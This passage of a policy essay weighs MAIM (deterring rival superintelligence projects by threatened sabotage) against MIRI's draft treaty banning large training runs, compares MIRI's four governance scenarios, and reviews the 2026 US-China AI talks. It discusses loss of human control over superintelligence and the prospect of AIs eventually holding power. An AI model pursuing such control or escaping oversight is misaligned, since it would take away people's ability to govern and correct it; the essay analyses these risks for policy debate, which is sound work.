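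Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and other verification to improve it. This is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Abecassis's objection that the plan is circular. States are to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage and grow into verification. This works only if espionage is good enough at the start, and the DeepSeek episode suggests it may not be.

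Critics doubt that AI development includes any event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis thinks a red line at recursion would come too late anyway, because a recursion might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no one has taken down the power grid.

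The comparison makes MAIM look better than it is, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas full automation of research is likely to arrive gradually, as people hand over one task after another. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably visible already, in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents do. If so, an official in Beijing would have struggled to name the month when an American company crossed the line.

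On escalation, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review from Trump's first term, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that living with American dominance is safer than attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja admire this kind of threat for its useful vagueness. If it is strong enough to protect the power grid, it may also protect an American superintelligence project by deterring the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

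Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised a different objection, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis likewise expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's work, but neither side ever brought AI development to a halt. To deter a determined government, rivals would have to threaten things other than its AI, which makes a wider war more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND group's warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

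Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They add that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter, since the threat makes a racing state spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods. This shows that MAIM might slow a race. They also claim that no state would press on regardless of the consequences against such a robust response, but this is a prediction about leaders under extreme pressure, and they offer little evidence for it.

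### Is MAIM already in force?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, but they also claim that the AI superpowers already live under it. If they are right, it hardly matters that Trump's officials never mentioned it, because a government cannot opt out by ignoring a rival's power to wreck its data centres. The rival decides whether to use that power. MAIM's proponents were more cautious in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers, where they wrote only that they expect it to "become the default regime".

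The cautious version fits the evidence better. American AI projects are probably vulnerable to a determined state, though Mazarr doubts that either the US or China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. But this vulnerability can deter a government only if its officials take it into account. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, the world had seen no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr finds that neither side seems to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Secret sabotage may already be happening, but it won't deter a victim who blames faulty equipment. Nothing in Vance's speech or the Action Plan suggests that fear of an attack held back any American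 project.

The United States may also be able to opt out of MAIM eventually. Wildeford and Delaney describe how it could do so by promising massive retaliation for any attack, hardening its AI projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that defending AI projects in the near term would take a lot of time and effort and make the builder less competitive. The United States therefore cannot escape its vulnerability to sabotage for now, but that vulnerability alone does not create a working system of deterrence.

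Few of these writers were judging American policy. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis wrote before the Action Plan came out, and Arnold, who wrote three weeks after it, was concerned with MAIM. Their doubts about MAIM do not support racing. Abecassis wants red lines drawn much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, which would restrain American companies more than MAIM does. Mazarr is closest to the administration because he favours continued investment and well-protected, dispersed data centres. But he wants America to avoid falling behind, whereas Trump wants it to dominate, and he proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI.

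RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race to build AI that matches human abilities, driven by the belief that the winner gains a lasting advantage, would endanger the United States. They too recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration's approach risks defeat by a rival, war, and the loss of human control over AI. They accept only part of the case for MAIM on war. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an activity that looks harmless, but think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself quickly. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that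 American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

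## The policy compared with an international ban

If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, the United States could also avoid losing a race by agreeing with China that neither will race. Two proposals from late 2025 describe such an agreement, one in a single sentence and the other in a draft treaty.

### What a ban would prohibit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In the organisers' polling, 64% agreed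 with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The statement contains no limit that an inspector could check, and it does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fills in many of these details. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller runs freely.

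The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the world's AI chips, using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a generous estimate, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit, where the prohibition starts, but only a week to reach the lower one, where monitoring is required. The chip rule would therefore enforce the prohibition much better than the monitoring requirement.

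The draft's most controversial provision restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could train it without a permit a few months later. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

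The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AIs can automate AI research, which is earlier than MAIM's supporters would threaten sabotage.

The United States could not accept such a treaty without changing the Action Plan, because the plan seeks the world's most powerful models and American companies have already passed the treaty's limit. The full-stack exports would also make a ban harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to find and monitor every large group of chips sold abroad. The plan's measures against smuggling, including location verification, would help the inspectors, though.

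### What Kratsios refused

In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. He spoke before the statement and the MIRI draft came out, so he was not responding to either.

Kratsios (2026) repeated the point in broader terms in New Delhi in February 2026, at the successor to the Paris summit where Vance had spoken. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and added that the administration had said so many times. He argued that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that countries should not join international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also complained that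 the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up a "general atmosphere of fear".

A state can refuse to let the UN govern AI and still sign a treaty with another state. The Security Council remark was about international bodies, while MIRI's draft gives the decisions to the United States and China. The New Delhi sentence is broader, because a worldwide limit on training runs is global governance of AI in any ordinary sense, whoever administers it. Such a limit would also need the kind of central technical authority that Kratsios called bureaucracy. But he was mostly arguing against regulators who would slow the adoption of AI products, and he did not mention a prohibition on superintelligence.

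The day before Kratsios spoke at the Security Council, Trump promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention has banned a whole class of weapons since 1975 but has no inspection system. Trump was therefore willing to support a global prohibition on biological weapons, and even to strengthen it with verification. His proposal used AI to verify compliance but did not subject AI itself to verification.

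The Action Plan supports cooperation among like-minded nations to encourage AI that fits their shared values. It says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or come under Chinese influence. This approach allows agreements among allies, but a ban would be useless without China, which the plan treats as the main rival.

### Cheating and verification

Administration officials said little about why a ban would fail, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives reasons for rejecting a moratorium. It argues that armed forces are unlikely to stop when a model acquires the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, because they want those capabilities. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty needs the threat of force behind it,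 which MAIM could supply.

Scher and colleagues accept most of this. They expect China and America each to assume the other is hiding chips, so they do not rely on either government to declare its chips voluntarily. They also accept that force may be necessary. Their enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project. Their case for verification is that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. But methods for remotely checking what a chip is doing are at an early stage, so inspectors would need continuous physical access, which could leak secrets.

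A country could also break the agreement openly and, if it still had its chips, might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time it needed to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep using today's AI, a choice that makes their treaty easier to sign but also easier to break.

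Critics of an international ban are right that nobody could verify one immediately. Governments can develop ways to verify a ban if they want to, but US policy in 2025 included no effort to do so.

The value of a ban also depends on whether a rival would gain by cheating. Suppose an American official values winning the race at 100, and both defeat and loss of control at zero. The official expects a 10% chance that people lose control of the AI and, if they don't, a 70% chance of beating China. Racing is then worth 63, so a halt that both countries keep is better if the official values the present balance of power at more than 63. An official in Beijing who accepted the same odds would value racing at only 27. But if China races regardless, an American halt is worth zero and racing is the better choice.

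On these numbers, both governments could prefer a halt if each can see that the other is keeping to it. An official who expects to win more often, or who thinks the risk of losing control is tiny, will reach a different conclusion. Rendall and colleagues' paper supports the case for restraint because the dangers it describes (defeat, war and loss of control) would all fall on the country that chose to race. An American government could therefore accept that case out of self-interest alone.

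A halt by the United States alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues think that it might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

### Lost benefits and speculative risks

Kratsios's main objection was the harm delay would cause. In New Delhi, he warned against treating AI like nuclear power, which he described as a foundation for abundance that countries had abandoned for decades. He said policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" also protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

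Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo beneficial AI, give up America's lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Existing models would remain available, which partly answers the objection because Kratsios called adoption the critical bottleneck. But they would not help a patient whose disease only a more capable model could have cured. The nuclear comparison also supports Kratsios less than he supposed, because most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and many of them still run power reactors.

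He also warned that centralising AI in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. The draft treaty requires governments to track researchers and monitor data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of it. This reply assumes that the company could control superintelligence, which they doubt elsewhere.

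Supporters of the policy and supporters of a ban disagree most deeply about how dangerous AI is. Kratsios called the risks "speculative", and Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the technology was "almost completely good", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Scher and colleagues cite people who build or study AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

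These figures are opinions, and most of the survey's respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance would be intolerable in any other industry. Calling the risk speculative does not show that it is small, and neither Kratsios nor Trump offered a lower estimate or a reason for one. The Action Plan itself says that developers poorly understand how their models work.

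### MIRI's four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI paper, compares a ban with three other courses governments might take. Under "Off Switch and Halt", states build the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere and then probably use them. Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves most decisions to companies, and "Threat of Sabotage" is close to MAIM. The paper rates each option for four dangers.

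| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

The 2025 policy was mostly Light-Touch, with some of the aims of National Project. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper compares Light-Touch to the situation in April 2026 and adds that governments in such a world might intervene mainly to keep important research from competing powers, while companies stay in charge. That describes the Trump administration's approach well, though the administration worried more about chips than research. MIRI rates the risk of war slightly lower under Light-Touch than under National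 Project, partly because the race would be quieter, but an administration that promises "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance gives up some of that advantage.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they expect people to lose control of superintelligence by default if companies build it soon. Nothing would prevent this under Light-Touch, and a National Project would run the same risk under government management. MIRI doubts that an American victory would last, because the AIs would eventually hold the power. Threats of sabotage might slow development, but countries that had given up on dominance could still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

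In the table, a halt is at least as good as every alternative on every danger, so the ranking would hold even if MIRI were wrong about loss of control. But the ratings leave out the benefits lost under a halt, and they apply to a halt that governments have already achieved. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but don't rate the danger of a failed halt, in which cautious countries stop and a less cautious one continues in secret. An official who thinks that outcome likely could accept every rating and still refuse to sign. The same official would have less reason to refuse an off switch, which MIRI recommends building first and which does not commit any country to a halt.

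### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI, the first under this administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington.

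On 24 September, the day of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. He meant leaving the rules unchanged, whereas a ban would hold the technology itself in place. In the same post, reproduced in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice prosecutes companies after they break the law, which is of little use against an accident that kills everyone.

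Both governments then announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China called it an AI dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

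These texts don't limit what either country may build. Even the duty to report is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

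In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The phrase "next exchange" suggests that officials counted the September talks as the first, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November. The two presidents did meet again, on 19 November in Shenzhen.

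Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at their summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo is a news aggregator, and its phrase is weak evidence of a substantive agreement. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not discussed a definition, which negotiators of a ban would have to settle first.

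Bessent gave one concrete example the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first standard is broader because it covers all military decisions involving AI, not just major actions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. It would in any case restrict only how armed forces use AI, so a company could build a superintelligence without breaking it.

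Trump restated his opposition to regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in the same city. IANS quotes him, from White House pool reports, as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". In the Turkish report by Anadolu Ajansı, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation. If he said "globalist", he was repeating what Kratsios had told the UN; if he said "robust", he was refusing strict rules from any source, including a treaty with Xi. Under either wording, he also opposed "anything to control" the technology, which would include a ban. Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

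Supporters of a ban can still find some use in the talks. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a working incident channel would be a modest example. Arms-control agreements have often developed this way, though usually between governments that both wanted limits. Bessent, however, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.
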